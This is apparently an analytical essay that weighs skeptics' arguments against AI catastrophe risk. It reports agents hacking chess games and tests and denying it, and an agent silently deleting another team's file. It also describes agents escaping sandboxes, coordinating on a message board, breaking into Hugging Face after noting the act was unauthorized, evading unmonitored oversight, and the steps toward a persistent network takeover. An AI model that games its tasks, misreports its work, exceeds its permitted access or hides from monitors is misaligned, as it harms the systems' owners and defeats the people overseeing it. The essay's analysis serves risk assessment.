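Heylighen, a researcher at the Free University of Brussels, tries to refute both of Bostrom's claims with a single argument, published in August 2026. It uses the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI research. Before acting, an agent has to work out which of countless facts and possible consequences matter, and it cannot do this by checking them all.

1. In any realistic situation, the possible sequences of events are far too numerous to examine. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible games. That is more than the number of particles in the universe.
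2. An intelligent agent must therefore pick out what is relevant before it starts calculating.
3. Values do this picking. In animals, taste and pain evolved alongside perception. A language model learns from human writing which continuations are plausible, and absorbs human values along with the facts.
4. So intelligence cannot be separated from values, and a machine that cared only about one rigid goal would lose its filter and drown in possibilities.

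Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis fails for language models because they learned what to do and what is acceptable from the same texts. Asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, a model might propose new materials, but he puts the probability that it would suggest human flesh at zero. He says instrumental convergence fails as well, because a goal such as removing every obstacle can never be completed. The machine would have to plan for hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and then for the side effects of its own precautions. If it replaced wood with metal to stop termites, for example, it would have to deal with rust.

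The first two steps are sound, but the third is weak because the filter doesn't have to consist of human values. Stockfish, a chess program that can beat any human, has the single goal of winning. It avoids examining 10^88 games by estimating how promising a position is and dropping the hopeless lines. Heylighen objects that such shortcuts tend to work for only one type of problem. But a general agent can learn many of them, and what counts as relevant depends on the goal, even when the goal is harmful. A burglar planning a break-in, for example, can ignore irrelevant facts such as sunspots.

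The frame problem also rules out only perfect planning, such as finding the best possible way of making paperclips or preparing for every conceivable obstacle. A dangerous machine would only have to plan better than the people trying to stop it. Heylighen argues separately that it might not plan much better, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in areas such as politics and markets, where reliable information is scarce. That is a reason to doubt the machine's power, whatever its goal.

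Heylighen's point about human text is more persuasive. A model that has learned from billions of documents starts with a good idea of what people find acceptable, so its goals will not be drawn at random from all possible goals. But a model can know a norm without following it. Heylighen shows that a model will complete "Killing innocent people is" with words such as "morally wrong", but a murderer could do the same. Developers also train models further to succeed at tasks, and he himself warns that strong pressure to maximize one measure leads to reward hacking. He also accepts that a model trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He trusts guardrails to prevent that, but the model would be taking a harmful step because it seemed to help.

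Heylighen also argues that language models have no drives of their own. An animal has to keep itself alive, while a model produces text for someone else and gets its goals from the user's prompt. That may be right, but the paperclip scenario doesn't require such drives, because the machine in it also gets its goal from its user.

### "Contrived" and "preposterous"

Gary Marcus and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker have both dismissed the paperclip example. Marcus wrote in July 2025 that he had always found many extinction scenarios "contrived" and gave Bostrom's as his example. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, called most such scenarios "preposterous", starting with the machine that uses our bodies as raw material. Both are judging how likely a particular story is, and it is certainly unlikely. But the story is a thought experiment about what happens when a powerful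 machine has any badly chosen goal.

Pinker wrote his letter in September 2026 in reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, who had challenged him to a public debate. Pinker's first argument is that the people he calls doomers treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can grow until it becomes omniscience (quoted in full in Alexander, 2026, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*). Pinker thinks of an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

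Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just below the human level. He wrote that mental abilities tend to rise together in people and other animals, and also from one generation of AI to the next. He also reminded Pinker of sceptical comments from 2019, 2022 and 2023 that later models had made outdated.

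Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which the AI kills everyone. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026) reports in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points" and argues again that intelligence is a mechanism. Pinker is right that nobody can calculate these odds from past cases. But a number without a firm basis may be too low as easily as too high, so this criticism doesn't show that the risk is small.

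If abilities are patchy, as Pinker suggests, perhaps no machine will ever be good at everything a takeover requires. But a machine with patchy abilities could also be excellent at getting results and poor at working out what people wanted from it.

### Agents that satisfy the letter of a task

Researchers now have a good deal of evidence about what agents do when a task has a loophole. In one experiment, Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, which they had no chance of beating. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs.

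Marcus had taken o3's illegal chess moves as evidence that it had no world model. In Palisade's test, the same model understood the computer well enough to see that it could win by changing a file, so its weakness at chess was no safeguard against it finding another way to win.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also cheat. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The denials might mean that the models recognized the cheating as something to hide, but language models are also often wrong about what they have done.

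If models cheat only because they misunderstand what people want, a clearer instruction should stop them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this by giving 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Without any warning, 37.1% of the successful results involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution or reading the answer from the testing system's files. The other two sets required legitimate solutions, and the stricter one also listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

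The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. This drop fits Mitchell's idea that a capable machine will do what we mean once it knows what we mean. But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. Incomplete instructions are unlikely to explain the remaining cheating, since the models had a list of what not to do.

The broadest comparison of models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on December 1, 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios are spread over 11 software environments and that the company repeated each variant five times. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another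 team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Twenty models took the test, with these results among them:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

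The differences at the top of the table are less certain than they look. With 25 scenarios and five repeats, a score of 0.8% could come from a single run. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether each case should count as cheating. The company pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. A model may also behave better if it recognizes that it is being tested. The rates depend on which scenarios the company chose, so they don't measure how often the same models cheat in everyday use.

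Even so, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be sampling error. It supports LeCun's opinion that engineers can do a lot about this problem. But companies also released the models at the bottom of the table, which counts against his assumption that developers will hold back machines that behave badly.

User reports give some idea of the damage so far. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them into categories, labelling 6.0% as reward hacking and 43.4% as overeagerness. Users suffered no real damage or a recoverable loss in nearly four fifths of the cases, and severe harm in 3.4%.

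The cheating in these results is far less serious than turning the world into paperclips, but it shows that capable agents can aim at something other than what their users wanted. That supports the first of Bostrom's claims in a modest form. The results are much weaker evidence for the second, because few of the agents had anything to gain from more power. The agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 to look for its answers come closer to supporting it. Faisal also reports that in research Anthropic published in August, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, which is some evidence that one can lead to the other.

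### The dependence test in both directions

A machine can have the wrong goal without understanding anything. The competence it needs to do harm depends on the scale of the harm. To turn the planet into paperclips, it would have to run every mine and factory without human help, so that scenario depends on physical competence as heavily as any could. Agents already have the digital competence to delete another team's files. Physical competence also would not matter much in intermediate cases, such as an agent that manages a company's payments or a hospital's records and pursues a target its owners chose badly.

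We can also apply the test to each reason not to worry by asking what a machine must be able to do before that reason holds for it.

| Reason for calm | What the machine must have | Does it cover a language model with no world model? |
|---|---|---|
| It will understand what we meant (Mitchell) | Common sense | No |
| Guardrails will reject harmful plans (LeCun) | The ability to predict what its plans will do | No |
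| It has absorbed human values from text (Heylighen) | A working knowledge of what people find acceptable | Only if text alone can supply that knowledge |
| It is too limited to be a threat (LeCun in 2024) | Nothing | Yes, for as long as the limits last |

The skeptics' two main ideas are therefore in tension. Mitchell's reason for calm applies to machines with common sense. If language models lack it, as her own doubts about their grasp of the world suggest, her argument is no reason to be calm about them, and we should expect agents that take instructions too literally. Heylighen is calm about language models because he believes they have picked up common sense from human writing. Marcus denies that they have, and worries partly for that reason.

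A skeptic could combine the two ideas and argue that machines will be too incompetent to do much harm until they have common sense, and that they will then know better than to do it. This argument works only if machines gain common sense before they gain the power to do harm, and if common sense gives them good intentions. The first condition already looks doubtful, because today's agents became good at operating software while still making mistakes that a considerate colleague would avoid. The second fails if a machine can understand a rule and break it anyway, as some models did in Kouremetis's strictest test.

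## Agents that escape supervision on computer networks

Agents that cheat on a task usually stay on the computers where their developers put them. In a more serious scenario, agents leave those computers, gain access to other people's systems and remain there even when the owners try to remove them. This happens entirely in software and requires neither robots nor a superintelligence, so a skeptic can't dismiss it by pointing out that language models reason poorly about physical objects such as seesaws.

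The best-known warning of this kind is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic. Writing in September 2026, Amodei worries that in 6–12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, and that this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a large number of hijacked computers under one controller, and a persistent one is hard to remove.

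In the Axios article *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) summarized Amodei as warning that swarms could take over the internet in as little as six months. This is close to what Amodei wrote, but it omits his condition that the swarm be more capable than some OpenAI agents were in July 2026 and stray as far from its developers' intentions as they did. He also wrote only that such a swarm could be capable of a takeover, without predicting one. The period he gave was March to September 2027. The damage he put a figure on is economic, though he thinks it would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

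### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face (a company whose website hosts AI models and data sets) and took control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

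The agents were looking for answers to their tasks. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from that group. The agents rarely gave up, and their methods became riskier the longer they worked on an impossible task.

The trouble had started in May, when agents in training that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave messages for one another. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. On July 4 the agents generated so much traffic that an internal service failed. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' message board, and restarted the tests. The managers handling the failure didn't know the significance of what the team had seen in May. By July 8 the agents had a new board.

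Over the following days, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. Then they turned back to OpenAI's network, where a security alert finally went off on July 19. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

An outside review found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises for the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which covered June 26 to July 13. The public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account for the first signs in May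 and the attack on the company's network in the final week.

The harm was small. The agents obtained passwords, similar credentials and a limited amount of private data, and they copied some private test material into a public data set. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. Amodei, who considers the incident a serious warning, acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

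OpenAI published extracts from the reasoning that the models write out as they work. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another stopped over a similar doubt, then resumed when a different agent posted an approval that it had no authority to give. Some agents read the message board and refused to take part. Others got in each other's way and complained about it. Amodei's description of the swarm as a fanatically devoted collective fits some of these agents much better than others.

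### Tens of thousands of incidents

More cases came to light over the next two months. Futrelle (2026) reports in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that Anthropic's agents had hacked four other companies and Meta's had hacked one. OpenAI's agents had also broken into a German wiki and targeted RubyGems, a code repository used across the software industry. The researchers who discovered the RubyGems case said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". The Decoder adds that METR had documented dozens more incidents, involving all the major AI companies.

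The number of reported incidents rose sharply on September 26, when Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them. An incident here means any case in which a leading model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total includes failed attempts, and some incidents came from tests in which a company was deliberately trying to make its models misbehave. Mills's unnamed sources told her that most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm, but the investigations were still going on and could still find some.

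A total like this partly reflects how much testing the companies do. They make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If a company made 500,000 runs and its agents misbehaved in 2% of them, it would have 10,000 incidents. Mills gives one actual rate, for Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments. But Anthropic had chosen tasks that an agent could not complete without escaping, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower.

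Outside the laboratory, OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including US government ones. OpenAI said it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in was still the most severe incident the company had seen.

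### "Exactly what they've been asked to do"

LeCun is as calm about these incidents as he is about the risk of extinction. He told Forlini that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

The first of these claims is true only in a loose sense. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack the software in each task, but not to attack Hugging Face, and some agents wrote that they had not been asked to before they did it. LeCun may mean that training rewarded the models for getting answers, so they did whatever got answers. OpenAI's findings support this reading, because complicated forms of cheating became more common during one training run and the training reinforced them. But on this reading, his remark describes the danger instead of answering it. An agent that will do anything to earn a high score, including things its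 owners never requested, is pursuing the wrong goal in just the way that Bostrom's followers warn about.

LeCun blamed the sandbox in 2026, but three years earlier he had cited sandbox testing as a reason for confidence. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that people "are not stupid enough" to give "infinite power" to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. OpenAI followed this rule in July 2026. The main model involved was for internal research only, and the company was still testing it when the agents got out.

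At a meeting on industrial AI in Seoul on October 12, LeCun attributed recent AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms to faulty sandboxes and to companies that deploy agents without enough security expertise, according to a Chinese financial news site (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026). He accepted that people can trick language models into breaking their rules, and that further training alone can hardly constrain the models completely. He proposes a future system with guardrails on its plans, like those in his own design. He said building one won't be simple but is an engineering problem. He also thinks AI may eventually favour defenders over attackers, because defenders usually have more resources and can share what they learn more openly.

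The July break-in gives this remedy some support. An agent predicted that it was probably breaking the rules, but nothing forced it to act on that prediction. A separate check with the power to stop the agent might have stopped it. OpenAI already uses a similar automatic reviewer for its public products, and when the company later ran it on records of the incident, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. So part of LeCun's remedy seems to work with language models, and companies can use that part without waiting for his new kind of machine.

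His complaint that AI laboratories understand cybersecurity poorly does not by itself justify his calm. Forlini reports that a safety researcher at OpenAI made the same complaint that week and gave it as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world".

### Agents without desires

Much of the public argument was about how to describe what the agents had done. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular account in which "civilisations" of agents rose, grew giddy and died. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, called it dangerously misleading, and Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprinted the core of his argument with approval. Seth grants that the agents did unexpectedly bad things, but he insists that they feel nothing, want nothing and cannot die, and that they simply follow their code, much as water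 runs downhill.

He says the wording matters because people who think of agents as living beings pay less attention to the lax sandboxing and testing that let the attack happen. They may also misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and may start campaigning for the rights of software on the grounds that it can suffer.

The first reason is good and close to LeCun's, but the second is weaker. The agents' attack on Hugging Face came out of training rather than code instructing them to do it, and saying that an agent was "looking for the answers" predicts what it will do next fairly well. People can use that kind of description without believing that the agent has experiences, as they do when they say that a chess program is trying to trap a queen. Seth's comparison is also less comforting than he intends, because water leaks through cracks in a dam even though it has no desires.

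Marcus doesn't treat agents' lack of desires as a reason to relax. On the day that Mills published her report, Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, called for a "temporary recall of general-purpose agents" until companies could fix the problems. He suspected that some of the incidents were illegal. He argued that companies had pressed ahead because agents use far more computing than chatbots do and so bring in more revenue. About two weeks earlier, he had told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. The two positions are consistent because agents, like cars with bad brakes, can be dangerous enough to recall without having desires.

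He also writes that he foresaw all this, and cites warnings going back to his US Senate appearance in May 2023. He did warn that agents would cause security problems. But one of the posts he reproduces, from August 2025, is about a malicious add-on to a coding tool that emptied somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. In that case, a human thief exploited an agent's users, which is a different problem from agents breaking into a company without anyone telling them to.

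Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and teaches at Stanford, also distinguishes extinction scenarios from the risks of agents. In an interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he called it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems would come alive, realize that people were exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, but says that agents are different. The risks he takes seriously include cybersecurity and product liability. His objection is to a story about conscious, resentful machines. It doesn't rule out the network scenario, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need resentment to do so.

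In March 2026, four months before the break-in, Mitchell complained to Riley that people describe AI systems as sentient, devious and scheming, and that politicians partly believe this and make policy accordingly. She also recalled Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who worried in the 1960s and 1970s that people would trust machines too much and give up control to them in harmful ways. She thinks his worries are still relevant. An agent doesn't have to be devious for Weizenbaum's concern to apply, and the July incident fits it fairly well, since OpenAI had left powerful agents running without the monitors it used elsewhere.

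### What the agents had to predict

Nothing the agents did in July required physical competence. They had to predict how servers would respond to commands and what other agents would do with a message. They also tried to predict how OpenAI would mark their work, but got this wrong. Most already had the right answer to their task, but after reading public documents about the test, they believed that the marking program would also check whether they had found it properly. OpenAI's version had no such check. In many cases, this mistake kept agents attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer, without improving their scores.

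LeCun said in Seoul that language models don't reliably predict the consequences of their actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). This case supports his claim, but not the idea that the weakness makes agents safe. The agents' poor model of the marking program prolonged the attack, since a better one would have given them reason to stop. In the earlier formula, this case counts toward *a*, the chance that a missing competence causes a catastrophe by itself, although the result here was far short of catastrophe.

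The agents' unreliability also did little to protect Hugging Face, because there were so many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 700 agents had an independent 0.5% chance of finding a way in. The chance that at least one would succeed is 97%. The message board then made one agent's discovery available to all the others.

The scenario also falls within the area where LeCun concedes that language models are strong, because computer networks run on code. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as saying at the Seoul meeting that current AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. He added that AI taking over the world is science fiction and that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. This argument from incapacity concerns a much larger scenario, since an agent can break into a company's servers without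 being able to control humanity. For the network scenario, d, the share of the risk that depends on physical competence, is close to zero, so the risk would stay almost the same even if language models never learned to handle a cup.

LeCun's dismissal of this scenario therefore depends on containment, and in particular on his claim that the incidents were "totally preventable".

### Preventable incidents can still be likely

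To show that an incident was preventable, someone has to name a measure the company could have taken at the time and show that it would have stopped the agents. Ideally, they would also show that the company could still have done its work with that measure in place. OpenAI's investigation provides three kinds of evidence.

OpenAI had monitoring programs that read models' reasoning and raise an alarm, but it did not run them on these tests. The company found that the monitors it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This finding may slightly overstate the monitors' performance, because OpenAI had improved some of its monitoring for the review with hindsight. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could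 fall more than a hundredfold. The staff who noticed odd behaviour in late May could also have stopped the incident by phoning the right person.

So LeCun is probably right that OpenAI could have prevented this break-in, but he is less clearly right about the reason. OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws in other software. Outside critics are harsher. Jared Kubin, an investor whom Marcus quotes, called the errors "101 stuff" and asked where the humans were while the agents were crashing a server. Both accounts may be partly true. But a company can't design a sandbox to guard against flaws it doesn't know exist, so watching the agents may matter more than improving the sandbox.

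Such incidents can be preventable and still be likely. Drivers could prevent most car crashes, but people die in them every day. Suppose agents attack infrastructure in one run in a thousand. A hundredfold improvement would reduce this to one in 100,000, and a company that made a million runs would still expect ten attacks. Most would probably be minor, but if agents share what they find, one success can be enough to cause serious harm.

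Prevention also has to work at every company. If five companies each independently had a 95% chance of avoiding a serious escape in a given year, the chance that at least one failed would be 23%. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. People who download an open-source model can run it without a sandbox or monitor.

People inside the industry disagree about whether fixes can prevent similar incidents. Some at OpenAI told Mills they regard the Hugging Face break-in as a one-off, because the testing was unusual and controls have improved since. Security researchers agree that simple fixes would have prevented some of the most alarming parts of the incident. Other executives and safety researchers have limited confidence that companies can prevent all such behaviour. They point out that agents are extremely persistent, and that a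 company would have to anticipate every route an agent might take, including ones no human has thought of.

Better records could partly settle whether LeCun's confidence in engineering is justified. If he is right, the number of serious escapes per million runs should fall over the next year even as models become more capable, and outsiders should be able to check the figures. If the rate stays level while agents get better at hacking, his confidence will look misplaced, at least for today's companies. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. Amodei has promised outside evaluators continuous access to Anthropic, similar to what its employees have, and wants governments to require the same of its competitors.

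### From a break-in to lasting control

The incidents so far cover only part of the scenario Amodei describes.

| Step | What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 | What a persistent takeover of networks would need |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the permitted environment | Did so, and did so again after repairs | The same |
| Enter other systems | Broke into a few organizations | Break-ins faster than owners can repair the damage |
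| Work together | Shared discoveries, with quarrels and refusals | Cooperation that survives the loss of a message board |
| Avoid notice | Went largely unnoticed for weeks, while the monitors were off | Hiding from people who are actively searching |
| Keep going after discovery | Did not show that they could | Copies of the model running where its developer cannot reach them |

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the independent investigation, thinks the incident came closer to a takeover than it may appear from this table. Futrelle quotes her as writing that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody has a way to measure that, and the remaining steps may well be the hardest. She makes a stronger point that the world might not get another warning this clear, because future swarms may cover their tracks better and companies may patch over the visible problems.

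The last row of the table matters most. The models controlling the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so staff could start shutting down the tests as soon as they understood what was happening, and could lock away the main model's weights. To survive such a response, a swarm would need a copy of the weights and somewhere to run them. A typical botnet of home and office computers would not be enough, because a leading model needs specialized data-centre chips. Agents would have to hijack those chips or rent them under a false name. Both depend on digital and social competence, so neither is obviously out of reach, but the Hugging Face incident doesn't show that agents can do either. OpenAI has since tightened access to its weights.

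The incidents also don't show a route from networks to physical power. The agents took over servers but had no control over the people who can unplug them. A swarm could hold a network against determined owners only by stopping engineers from cutting cables, wiping machines and closing data centres, which would take robots or human helpers. At that point physical competence matters again, and so do the skeptics' doubts about it. However, owners may hesitate to switch off systems they rely on. After the agents' traffic brought down OpenAI's internal service on July 4, the company had its tests running again within days.

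## People who use AI to attack others

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to, but people can also aim such agents at a target on purpose. The attacker then supplies the goal, can correct the AI when it goes wrong, and can do any physical work. This weakens two of the reasons skeptics give for not worrying about a takeover. An AI's lack of desire to dominate anybody doesn't help if its user has that desire, and a user with common sense can make up for some of what the AI lacks.

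LeCun, Marcus and Mitchell all accept that misuse is a danger. When The Hub interviewed the Munk debaters in June 2023, LeCun said misuse had been "a legitimate concern since the invention of technology". Mitchell called bad actors "the only plausible" route to an existential catastrophe, but did not believe in that route either. She doubted that AI would give people an incredibly powerful new way to destroy humanity, and thought an attacker would have to get through too many layers of a resilient society. In July 2025 Marcus wrote that his main fears had been about bad actors, not malicious robots. He thought most such scenarios, including home-made biological weapons, could eventually be stopped, perhaps after a lot of damage but far short of extinction.

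Mitchell and Marcus are therefore mainly denying that misuse would kill everyone. What they say is compatible with an attack that kills ten million people. LeCun goes further and doubts that AI will give attackers any advantage. He gives different reasons for biological weapons, cyberattacks and persuasion, and only his argument about biological weapons relies on what language models fail to understand.

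### LeCun's case on biological weapons

In March 2024, Yann LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that a growing number of studies showed that a language model does not help anyone design or build a biological or chemical weapon if they already have a search engine and a library. He added that having instructions is very different from carrying them out. Even with a precise list of instructions for building a rocket engine, he said, a team of 50 experienced engineers would still blow up a dozen before one worked. He said that weapons also require "expertise in the real world".

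Fridman suggested that this was the common sense they had discussed earlier, the unwritten knowledge needed to turn instructions into physical results, and LeCun replied, "Yeah, exactly." This is the clearest case of LeCun dismissing a particular catastrophe on the grounds that AI lacks a world model.

He needs both of his claims, the one about search engines and the one about practical expertise. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker has a workable plan, which has probability p, and then carries it out in the laboratory, which has probability h. The chance of success is

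p × h.

A language model that didn't raise h could still multiply the danger by raising p. If p is 20% with a search engine and 80% with a language model, the danger becomes four times as great, whether h is 50% or 1%. Difficult laboratory work keeps the absolute danger small but doesn't cancel the increase.

In early 2024 LeCun had some evidence for his claim about search engines. RAND had suggested in October 2023 that language models could assist in planning a biological attack, and LeCun objected that its report oversimplified what it takes to make such a weapon. According to DailyAI, the same researchers concluded in a follow-up that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk. But the models improved. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, argued that models could already guide motivated users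 towards developing biological weapons.

LeCun also told Fridman that nobody, not even a country, had used biological weapons, because attackers usually cannot protect their own people from them. In fact, Japan used them in China during the Second World War. The risk to their own people does deter most governments, but it would do little to stop a small group whose members are willing to die.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

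The best evidence on practical expertise comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Earlier laboratory trials of this kind were short or had ten participants or fewer. This one had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, all with very little laboratory experience. The researchers gave 77 of them internet access and the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

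For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could use a laboratory for four hours each weekday. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. They had safety training but no technical instruction, and could try each task as often as they liked. The study's main measure was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks.

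| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with language models and five without them finished. According to a summary by one of the people who ran the trial (METR, 2026), the lack of a significant effect surprised many experts.

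The result supports LeCun, but less strongly than the table suggests. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if language models had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that having a language model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference or even reduced success slightly, but they probably did not make beginners three times as likely to succeed.

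The language models seemed to help modestly. In the task that involved growing cells, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Those with language models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with language models was ahead at 21. But that group became less convinced over time that the models were helping, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model. The ratings for YouTube fit LeCun's belief that text leaves out much of what people need to know about physical work.

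A real attacker would face some obstacles that the trial removed. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and they tested the steps separately, so nobody had to complete a project from start to finish. But an attacker could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks and would now have better models.

A would-be attacker also needs more than laboratory skill to cause an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future version of the trial found a larger effect, with language models making beginners five times as successful. That is much less than a fivefold increase in risk, but it would still be a very large change for a risk of this kind.

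### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Many people took the trial as evidence that hands-on skill was the obstacle. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, which works to prevent biological attacks, then reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes what they found in one task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and then join them by hand. Choosing the pieces means comparing sequences of letters, which is the kind of work with symbols that LeCun agrees language models do well.

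Of the 60 people in the language-model group who requested materials, many asked for both right and wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked. The models had often given them incorrect advice. In the original analysis, it looked as though most had failed at the laboratory bench, because 56 had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task.

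These figures put p, the chance of having a workable plan for this task, at roughly 48% (29/60), and h, the chance of carrying it out, at roughly 41% (12/29). If better models had given all 60 people a workable plan and h had stayed at 41%, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that much of the failure came from planning, where models have improved. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A new trial would be needed to show how much this helps in the laboratory.

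Language models help beginners a lot in tests done entirely on computers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, cites a study of eight sets of biology tasks relevant to security, in which beginners with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. This is strong evidence against LeCun's claim that a language model adds nothing to a search engine, at least for 2026 models. However, answering set questions is easier than producing a plan that works.

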